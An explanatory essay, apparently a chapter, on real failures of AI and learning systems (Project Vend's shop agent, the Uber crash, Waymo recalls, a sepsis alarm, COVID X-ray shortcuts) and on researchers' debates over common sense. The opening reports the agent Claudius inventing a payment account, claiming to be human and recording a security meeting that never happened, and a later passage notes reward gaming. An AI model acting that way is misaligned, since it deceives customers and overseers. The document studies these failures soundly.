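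The shop lost money. Claudius sold metal cubes at a loss, and for a time it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. It charged $3 for a Coke Zero next to a fridge where employees could get one free, and it kept the price after a customer pointed this out.

An agent can recognise an error and soon repeat it, as Claudius did with its discounts. It gave Anthropic employees 25% off, although they made up nearly all its customers. When one of them questioned this, Claudius agreed there was a problem and, after more discussion, announced that it would end discount codes. Within days it was offering them again. A test that ended with the announcement would have counted the error as corrected.

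In another episode, Claudius returned to normal behaviour without finding the real cause of its error. It claimed to be a person and said it would deliver products wearing a blue blazer and red tie. When employees objected, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security staff. It was 1 April, and Claudius then recorded a meeting with security that never happened, in which it was told that someone had modified it as an April Fool's joke. It gave employees this explanation and then stopped claiming to be a person. Anthropic does not know what caused the episode or how Claudius recovered.

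### What changed in the second phase

Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (December 2025) covers a later phase, in which Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. The shop's results improved, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. Claudius now had a system for tracking customers and orders, a web browser, and an inventory that always showed what each item had cost. The inventory directly addressed the problem of selling at a loss, since Claudius no longer had to remember or look up costs.

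Anthropic counts required procedures among the most effective changes. When a customer asked for a new product, Claudius had to research the price and delivery time before it replied. It then quoted higher prices and longer waits, which were more realistic. Like the Verify-Backtrack Loop, this procedure made the agent check at a fixed point, whether or not it suspected an error.

A second agent, which acted as chief executive, was less useful. After Anthropic introduced it, discounts fell by about 80% and Claudius gave away half as many items. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and the new agent approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic notes that both agents used the same model and shared many weaknesses.

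Better prompts also reduced the unwise discounts, though by then employees had begun to tire of asking for them. The model, tools, instructions and customers' behaviour all changed during the project, so the results don't show how much each change contributed. The customers were also unusual, since many were deliberately trying to make the agent fail.

People still had to catch some errors. An engineer asked Claudius for a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. The chief executive agent praised the idea, researched suppliers and drafted terms for 400 pounds of onions. It cancelled the plan only after another employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

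## Driverless cars and clinical prediction in use

The Anthropic staff who took part in Project Vend knew it was an experiment, but driverless taxis and hospital alarms affect people who never agreed to test anything. Outsiders often investigate when these systems fail. An accident investigation can show how one failure happened, but not how common such failures are. A clinical audit can measure that because it counts every patient over a period.

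### A pedestrian with a bicycle in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at about 45 mph, with an employee in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents, reconstructed the software's decisions from the car's logs. According to its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian.

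The software predicted an object's path from its past positions and from a goal assigned according to its type. It assigned a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane. It assigned no goal to an object of unknown type, labelled "other", and so predicted that the object would stay where it was. Whenever an object's label changed, the software stopped using that object's earlier positions.

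| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stays still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between the two |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Other | Stays still, partly in the car's lane |
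| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The woman was walking towards the car's lane the whole time. The software could have detected this from two of her positions a second apart, but each time it changed her label, it treated her as a new object and ignored her earlier positions. When it kept a label long enough to predict her movement, it usually predicted that she would travel along the road, as vehicles and bicycles do.

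The right label might not have been enough, because the designers had given pedestrians no goal of crossing the road away from a crosswalk. The software could predict such a crossing only from a person's movement, and only while it kept labelling them a pedestrian. Yet the situation was familiar to Uber. The company trained its operators to expect people crossing in the middle of a block, operators told investigators that they met them routinely, and Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. The missing goal and the discarded positions were design choices, so this crash is weak evidence about the limits of learning from data.

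The software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. Its designers had made it hold back the brakes for one second, while it checked the hazard or the operator took over, to avoid sudden braking at false alarms. After that second it could no longer prevent the collision, so it sounded an alert and planned only a gradual slowdown. If the car had braked steadily at the software's limit of 7 m/s² as soon as it recognised the emergency, and the brakes had responded at once, the impact speed would have been about 17 mph instead of 39 mph.

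The car, a Volvo, also had its own emergency braking, which Uber's system switched off whenever it was driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

Neither the software nor the operator supervising it corrected the error in time. The operator looked down for about five of the last six seconds and started to steer 0.02 seconds before the impact. The NTSB named her distraction by her phone as the probable cause. It listed Uber's inadequate safety culture, Arizona's weak oversight and the pedestrian's crossing while impaired by drugs among the contributing factors.

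Uber's engineers later changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its label changed and to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere. They also removed the one-second delay. In Uber's simulation of the same crash, the new software braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. But the engineers already knew what had gone wrong, so the simulation is weak evidence of how the software would handle a different unexpected situation.

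### Dark traffic lights in San Francisco

Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs driverless taxis. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a person that it is safe to proceed. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed, and some cars held up traffic while they waited.

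SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that crews had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand and that a Waymo car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. It also reports over 1,500 stalled taxis, but that figure seems to count stoppages rather than cars. The Voice of San Francisco gives 1,593 stoppages and just over 800 cars in the area, so some cars must have stopped more than once. Each of these stoppages lasted at least two minutes, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*.

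Asking for help in an uncertain situation is usually better than guessing, and Waymo says the arrangement had worked in smaller outages. It failed when one event led hundreds of cars to request help at the same time. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this was a failure of operational management rather than of the cars' software. According to an analysis by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS), some of the taxis were also blocking one another. A system that treats each car separately may have trouble clearing such a jam, because the cars have to move in a particular order.

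People on the street noticed the problem immediately, and Waymo suspended the service. It then began giving the cars information about regional power cuts so that they would cross dark junctions "more decisively". This should reduce requests, but it also means a person will check fewer of the cars' decisions.

### Stopped school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In September 2025, some Waymo cars began driving on too early after stopping for these buses. Waymo explained the problem to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

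Waymo had designed its software not to obstruct buses and other priority vehicles. A new release changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. As a result, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way and drove past the bus to clear the road. Making way for a bus is normally sensible, but here the software put it ahead of the reason for stopping. The language models that recommended walking to the car wash made a similar error by giving a short distance more weight than the purpose of the trip.

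Waymo found the first known case, from 22 September, through its own monitoring. Its engineers identified the cause in October and updated all 3,067 cars in the fleet between 5 and 17 November. In the meantime, media reports had prompted NHTSA to open an investigation. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault, but no collisions. In December, it filed a recall, which for software is a formal report of a safety defect and its remedy.

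The school district in Austin, Texas, reported five more violations after the update, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Another occurred on 12 January 2026. According to NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the Waymo car correctly stopped for the bus and was the first vehicle to do so. It then sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out.

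The software update could not have prevented the assistant's mistake, because it addressed the cause that the engineers had found in October, and the same violation can have several causes. Such violations were not unique to software, since five of the six vehicles that passed the bus that morning were not Waymos. To compare Waymo's cars with human drivers, researchers would need to know how many stopped school buses each group encountered.

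In November 2026, NHTSA began to review whether the recall had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents under review happened after the update. Waymo replied that it had improved the cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March 2026. Both statements can be true if most of the later violations took place during the winter.

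### Closed lanes and flooded roads

Waymo's later recalls involved incidents much like the bridge closure in the opening example. In April 2026, six of its cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing freeway ramps and into construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered closed lanes by driving between the cones. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo said the problem arose because its cars failed to recognise construction zones, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

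In another recall, Waymo reported that on faster roads its cars could detect a flooded lane that might be impassable and slow down without stopping (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). Better detection alone would not fix this, because the fault is in how the car responds to what it detects.

Waymo restricted freeway driving after both sets of construction-zone incidents. It began to return to freeways on 25 June and had installed new software on all its driverless cars by 29 June. In November, California's motor vehicle department barred the cars from freeways because they had repeatedly entered construction zones. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, Waymo then stopped freeway driving throughout the US and filed another recall over the cars' handling of closed lanes, a problem for which it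 did not yet have a remedy. It reported no collisions or injuries from these events.

A second recall filed the same day followed a collision at a junction where an officer was directing traffic. The car had followed the officer's directions, but something then temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had finished updating the software for such situations two weeks earlier.

In these cases, Waymo could correct thousands of cars within weeks, far faster than anyone could retrain as many human drivers. But the cars did not correct themselves, and Waymo's first fix for construction zones did not satisfy the state regulator.

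### Fewer crashes despite repeated failures

Waymo's cars may crash much less often than human drivers. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* cites the company's figures from late 2025 of 80% fewer crashes with injuries and 91% fewer with serious injuries. Waymo also claimed 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

Comparisons of this kind divide crashes by miles driven, both for driverless cars and for people driving in similar places. In one of the most detailed, published in 2025, Kusano and colleagues found 92% fewer crashes with injured pedestrians over 56.7 million miles without a human driver. They worked for Waymo, but they published their methods in a scientific journal. The main difficulty is finding a fair human crash rate. People leave many minor crashes unreported, while Waymo has to report even slight contact, and the comparison is fair only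 if both groups drove on similar roads.

A crash rate can stay low even if a system always fails in some rare situation. Suppose that over 100 million miles, human drivers have 400 injury crashes and driverless cars have 80. Now suppose the driverless cars also encounter a stopped school bus 100 times over that distance and pass it illegally every time. If one of these violations injures a child, their total rises to 81, which is still about 80% fewer injury crashes than the human drivers have.

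The frequency of the school-bus violations is uncertain. The 12 citations cover about seven weeks, and Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). That is roughly one citation per 1.2 million miles. But police and bus cameras miss some violations, and mileage does not show how many stopped buses the cars met.

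Crash rates also leave out harm that involves no collision, such as the delay to the ambulance in San Francisco. They describe only the software that drove the miles counted. The school-bus fault appeared after one update and affected every car that received it, whereas a human driver's bad habit affects only one car. A good record before an update therefore cannot guarantee the same performance afterwards.

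The comparison is weakest for deaths because they are rare. About 1.2 people die on American roads for every 100 million miles driven, so a fleet as dangerous as the average would have about a 30% chance of driving that far without a death. Recalls and investigations cannot show whether a fleet is safer than average either, because they start from known failures. They are more useful for finding dangerous situations that do not show up in the average.

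### A sepsis alarm that missed most cases

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection, and doctors try to treat it early with antibiotics. Epic, a company whose software holds patient records for many American hospitals, developed a model that repeatedly calculated each patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it with little independent evidence of how well it worked.

In 2021, Wong, Otles and colleagues published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. External validation means testing a model on patients who weren't in the data its developers used. They examined 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital in 2018 and 2019, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. They counted an alert whenever the risk score reached 6, which is within the range recommended by Epic, the model's developer.

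Sensitivity is the share of real cases that a test detects. The model gave an alert in 843 of the stays with sepsis, so its sensitivity was

843 / 2,552 = 33%

It missed the other 1,709 and gave alerts in 6,128 stays without sepsis. Of all stays, 18% had an alert, and only 12% of those involved sepsis, so staff would have had to assess about eight patients to find one with the condition. Frequent false alarms take up time and can lead staff to ignore the true ones.

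Some false alarms are unavoidable when a condition is rare. Even a much better model, which detected 90% of sepsis cases and gave false alerts for 10% of other patients, would have been right in only 39% of its alerts at this hospital. The rarity of sepsis does not, however, explain the actual model's low sensitivity.

Doctors had already recognised many of the cases that the model did detect. Only 183 of the patients with sepsis (7%) had an alert and had not received antibiotics in time, and these were the patients the alert was most likely to help. The model could not detect its own misses, because a low score gives no sign that it is wrong. Doctors found many of the missed patients in their ordinary work, and outside researchers measured the failure years after hospitals began using the model.

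Epic revised its sepsis model in 2022. STAT, a medical news site, reported that Epic had changed its definition of sepsis, reduced the model's reliance on antibiotic orders, and advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients before using it. Local training reduces the distribution shift between the developers' hospitals and the one using the model.

*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) shows why the antibiotic orders mattered. The study examined the original model on about 77,000 stays at the same hospital. With scores from the whole stay, the model separated patients with and without sepsis well, with an AUROC of about 0.87. The AUROC fell to 0.62 with only scores from before a patient met the criteria for sepsis. With only scores from before doctors had begun to act on their suspicions, it was close to 0.5,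 no better than chance.

The model had apparently learned to recognise patients whom doctors already suspected of having sepsis. A doctor's order for tests or antibiotics is a good predictor of sepsis in past records, but it comes too late to serve as a warning. Relying on these orders resembles a shortcut, and it raises the model's score when the test uses data from the patient's whole hospital stay. Both audits examined the original model, so they do not show how well the revised one works.

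### X-ray detectors that recognised the source

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers published many neural networks that seemed to detect the disease in chest X-rays with very high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee investigated how such networks worked. They trained detectors of the same type on public collections of X-rays, in which the images of patients with COVID-19 often came from different hospitals than the images of patients without it.

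A detector could therefore get the right answer by recognising where an image came from. The networks performed almost perfectly on new images from the same sources but much worse on images from other hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues then mapped which parts of an image most influenced the result. These included the lungs, but also the letters marking the patient's left or right side and areas near the edge of the image. They also used image generators to alter X-rays until the detector changed its answer, which revealed some of the same cues. Hospitals use different markers and position patients differently, so these details served as shortcuts.

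The researchers audited detectors they had trained themselves, so the study does not show that such a detector harmed a patient. In a review of published models the same year, Roberts and colleagues examined 62 studies of machine learning for COVID-19 in chest X-rays and CT scans. They judged that none of the models was ready for clinical use, because of flaws in the methods or biases in the data.

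Developers can now look for such shortcuts in advance, but a correction that works at one hospital may not work at another. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang et al., 2024) tested chest X-ray models that used signs of a patient's age, sex or race as shortcuts. Training methods that discouraged this made error rates more equal between groups of patients at the original hospital, but the improvement often disappeared at other hospitals. A hospital that adopts a corrected model therefore still has to test it on its own patients.

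## Arguments and predictions by researchers

A hospital can test a sepsis model on its own patients, but no single test can show whether all systems that learn from data will have similar faults. Some researchers argue on theoretical grounds that all such systems will, because they lack something that common sense requires, but the researchers disagree about what that is.

### Knowing what matters in a situation

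The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus criticised AI research from the 1960s until his death in 2017. In *Why Heideggerian AI Failed* (2007), he says that the difficulty was always knowing which facts are relevant, not storing millions of them. Marvin Minsky had proposed giving programs "frames", which list the facts that normally matter in a typical situation, such as a birthday party. Dreyfus objects that a program must recognise the situation to choose the right frame. If it needs another frame to do that, it needs a third to choose the second, and so on without end.

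According to Dreyfus, people escape this regress because experience changes how a situation looks to them. In a warm classroom, a teacher notices the windows and ignores the chalk dust without searching a list of facts. People can also recognise when something unusual is relevant. Someone betting on a horse normally considers its age, jockey and past performance, but a good judge of horses who hears that the horse is allergic to goldenrod will see that the allergy may decide the race. Dreyfus concluded that things matter to people because of their bodies, needs and culture. He thought a program would need a detailed model of all these, and that nobody could build one.

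McCarthy and Hayes posed a slightly different problem, which was how to state in logic what an action leaves unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* reports that researchers have more or less solved this technical problem. It treats the philosophers' wider version separately.

*The Metaphysics We Train* (2026) disputes the usual reply to Dreyfus, which is that he was attacking hand-written rules, while today's networks learn from data. A transformer calculates how much weight to give each part of a text as it processes the rest, so nobody has to list what matters. The paper objects that calculating relevance is different from caring about it. This may be true, but it doesn't predict any particular error.

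Dreyfus and his brother Stuart had made a more testable argument in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988). They pointed out that a network has to treat new inputs as the same type as old ones, and that "the same type" can be defined in many ways. Puzzles that ask for the next number in a sequence also have more than one possible answer, but most people agree on which is reasonable. To judge what is reasonable as people do, a network might need the brain's structure, along with human needs, emotions and a body that can be injured.

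Learning theory supports the first part of this argument, since every learner needs an inductive bias that suits its world. The part about needs and bodies has held up less well. DeepSeek V4 Pro has no body, yet it did about as well as the human raters on CORE-100's paired everyday questions. People's needs shape what they write, so a model can apparently learn much of what matters to them from text. But those questions offered a choice between two written options, while Dreyfus was mainly concerned with skilled action in a changing situation.

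### Reckoning and judgement

Brian Cantwell Smith of the University of Toronto accepts that machines calculate extremely well. In *Reckoning and Judgment*, he calls this ability "reckoning" and attributes it to both hand-written programs and learning networks. The University of Toronto's summary of his 2019 book describes judgement as dispassionate, deliberative thought grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action. Smith argues that more computing power would not turn reckoning into judgement. He locates the barrier in how algorithms engage with the world, according to Philosophy Now's *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence by Brian Cantwell Smith*.

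The sepsis alarm is an example of reckoning. A doctor, by contrast, is responsible for the patient, so if the patient looks very ill but the score is low, the doctor has reason to distrust the score.

A critic can reply that Smith defines judgement to include ethical commitment, so no performance test could show that a machine has judgement. His distinction is testable only if it implies that machines will make certain mistakes, such as keeping to a plan after events have shown it to be wrong. AI agents do make that mistake, but in one set of computer tasks they also corrected about half their errors. This evidence suggests that machines differ from people in how often they make the mistake, which is a weaker claim than Smith's.

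### Explicit models of the world

According to *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026), the psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis argued in 2019 that statistical pattern recognition is not enough for robust generalisation, in which a system combines familiar parts in new ways. They want developers to build in explicit representations of time, space and causes, together with methods for reasoning about them.

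In 2020 they applied this criticism to GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI. According to *Problems in AI research and how the SP System may help* (2020), they mainly cited its errors in everyday reasoning as evidence that it did not understand what it wrote. In one test, a thirsty person absent-mindedly pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice. GPT-3 continued the story with the person drinking it and dying.

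Othello-GPT is the best counterexample to the strongest version of their argument. It learned to represent the board from lists of moves, without having a board built in. But the orbit model predicted the planets' motion accurately without learning a usable law of gravity, so networks can learn a model of their world but don't always do so. Building the knowledge in by hand is slow, as Cyc shows.

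The two sides have also moved closer together. Leading language models now write and run code, and Marcus has argued that this vindicates systems that combine networks with explicit rules. It does show that explicit programs are useful, but in the ARC maze game, the network wrote its own program to model the maze rather than using a model supplied by people.

### Predicting the consequences of actions

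Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks AI systems should learn from data but that text is the wrong thing for them to predict. In February 2025, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist, he told AFP that scaling up language models would not be enough to reach human-level AI (Fortune, 2025).

He also argues that errors accumulate. If each fragment of text has some chance of taking an answer off course, a long enough answer will almost certainly go wrong, and so will a long task for an agent that never corrects its errors. But reasoning models correct some of their errors, and error rates can be very low, so the argument doesn't establish a fixed limit on what language models can do.

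LeCun's alternative, which he proposed in 2022, is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA). An encoder converts the present observation *x* and a later observation *y* into lists of numbers, *s*(*x*) and *s*(*y*). A second network, the predictor, receives *s*(*x*) and an action *a*, and training reduces the distance *D* between its prediction and what followed:

*D*( *s*(*y*), Pred(*s*(*x*), *a*) )

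The system therefore doesn't have to predict every detail of *y*. In a film of a street, nobody can predict how each leaf will move, and the encoder can omit the leaves. But an encoder that gave every observation the same numbers would reduce the distance to zero and learn nothing, so designers need some way to make it keep information.

The system chooses an action by predicting the results of several and picking the one whose result comes closest to its goal. Asked about the car wash, it would predict that walking leaves the car at home, if its representation includes where the car is.

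Assran and colleagues at Meta tested such a system, V-JEPA 2, in 2025. They trained it on more than a million hours of video and then on about 62 hours of robot recordings. Using its plans, robot arms picked up and moved objects in laboratories that did not appear in its training data. This shows that the method works for simple tasks, but leaves open whether predicting text can also produce a good world model.

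*Future of AI Research*, a report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), argues that text leaves out the everyday knowledge writers assume their readers share, and that passively watching video doesn't teach a system how to act. But it adds that having a body is not strictly necessary for learning about cause and effect.

### The case for prediction and practice

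Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in 2023 that predicting text well requires understanding the events that produced it. He gave the example of a detective novel that a model has read up to the point, near the end, where the detective is about to name the murderer. To predict the name well in new novels, the model has to follow the plot and the characters' motives.

The argument is strongest for nearly perfect prediction. A less accurate model can improve in other ways, for example by learning that the murderer is rarely the first suspect. Sutskever himself said in a 2025 interview that models generalise much worse than people.

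*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a more moderate position, that current designs need only more scale, gradual improvements, and aids such as tools and written-out reasoning. As evidence, it says that scaling laws, the regular relationships between a model's prediction error and its size, data and computation, have been remarkably consistent. But a lower average error can hide failures in rare cases. *Position* (2026), which favours systems of agents over a single large model, also objects that each increase in scale brings less improvement.

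Other researchers expect AI systems to learn from experience what they can't learn from text. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton argue that agents should learn mainly from the results of their own actions. One of their examples is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that started from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated about 100 million more by reinforcement learning. A program can check a formal proof, but few everyday decisions can be checked this way. Silver and Sutton suggest using measurements from the world as rewards. For example, a health assistant could be rewarded based on its user's heart rate and sleep. Such a system could learn to improve those measurements without improving the user's health.

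Silver and Sutton agree with LeCun that systems should learn from the consequences of actions. The remaining dispute is largely about whether such practice can fix a network first trained to predict text, or developers need a different design from the start.

### What a survey of researchers measured

AAAI's report also included a survey of its community, in which 76% of those who answered the question thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. The survey had 475 respondents, about 20% of them students. Most (67%) were affiliated mainly with universities, and only 19% with corporate research. Respondents chose which topics to answer, so those with strong views may be over-represented. Just over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on AI with a physical body.

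The Decoder reported the result under a headline about language models, but the question covered all current approaches and was only about scaling them up. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) treats widely studied extensions of today's methods as part of the same paradigm and predicts that human-level AGI will need some of them. Someone with that view could answer "unlikely" without thinking a completely new approach is necessary.

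In the section on reasoning, 61.8% of respondents thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would be symbolic, meaning based on explicit rules and logic. This seems to favour Marcus and Davis. However, it is unclear how to measure the share of a system that is symbolic, so two respondents with the same expectations could give different percentages.

The answers date from March 2025 at the latest. According to the same report, the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic answered fewer than half of SimpleQA's factual questions correctly in December 2024. About a year later, Gemini 3 Pro answered well over half correctly. Respondents may have changed their minds since then, but researchers and company leaders still disagreed in January 2026, when speakers at Davos expressed clearly different views on how close current models were to human intelligence (Fortune,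 2026).

### Predictions about particular problems

Some sceptics have predicted that language models would not solve particular problems. On Lex Fridman's podcast in January 2022, LeCun said that if an object is on a table and someone pushes the table, everyone knows that the object will move too. He believed that no text explained this, so even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. By 2023, GPT-4 could correctly answer that the object would move.

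LeCun's example had failed, and so had one of his premises, because either some text did contain the fact or the model could infer it from other things people had written. Many people repeated his exact question online, so test contamination might explain a right answer to it, but is unlikely to explain right answers about other objects and surfaces. His wider claim, that text alone will not lead to human-level intelligence, doesn't depend on this example, so the failure weakens the support for that claim without refuting it.

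Marcus made a broader prediction in December 2022, three months before OpenAI released GPT-4. He expected GPT-4 to still make foolish errors that were hard to foresee, reason unreliably about the physical world, and hallucinate. He was right. For example, GPT-4 had trouble working out how many sisters Alice's brother has. But Marcus didn't say which problems it would fail, so almost any set of errors would have confirmed his prediction.

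In May 2022, he predicted that in 2029 AI would still be unable to do certain tasks, such as accurately describing what is going on in a film it watches or working as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen. These predictions are riskier because he named both the tasks and a date, and that date has not yet arrived.

When a model solves a critic's example, the critic can always find another, which may be an excuse or may show that the weakness remains. New, unpublished questions of the same kind can help to tell which. After language models had mastered the Winograd Schema Challenge, Davis, Marcus and three other researchers conceded in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) that the test had failed to measure common sense.

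Optimists have made poor predictions too. As Dreyfus and Dreyfus recount, Minsky predicted that researchers would substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence "within a generation". Within five years, he called it one of the hardest problems science had ever undertaken.

### A weakness that seemed to be solved

In February 2023, the psychologist Michal Kosinski suggested that language models might have developed a theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe. He reported that a November 2022 version of GPT-3 had solved 93% of a set of tasks about false beliefs. In one task, a bag full of popcorn is labeled "chocolate". Sam has never seen the bag and cannot see inside it. She reads the label, so she will believe that the bag contains chocolate.

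Later that month, the psychologist Tomer Ullman changed small details in such tasks. In one version, the bag was transparent, so Sam could see the popcorn, but the model still answered that she believed the bag contained chocolate. The model had apparently learned a shortcut from similar stories, in which a misleading label nearly always leads to a false belief.

Ullman's tests refuted the claim about that model but could not show how later models would do. In the final version of his study, published in 2024, Kosinski used new tasks and stricter scoring. To solve a task, a model had to answer correctly in eight versions of the story, including some in which the person knew the truth. The November 2022 model now solved only 20% of the tasks, while the June 2023 version of GPT-4 solved 75%.
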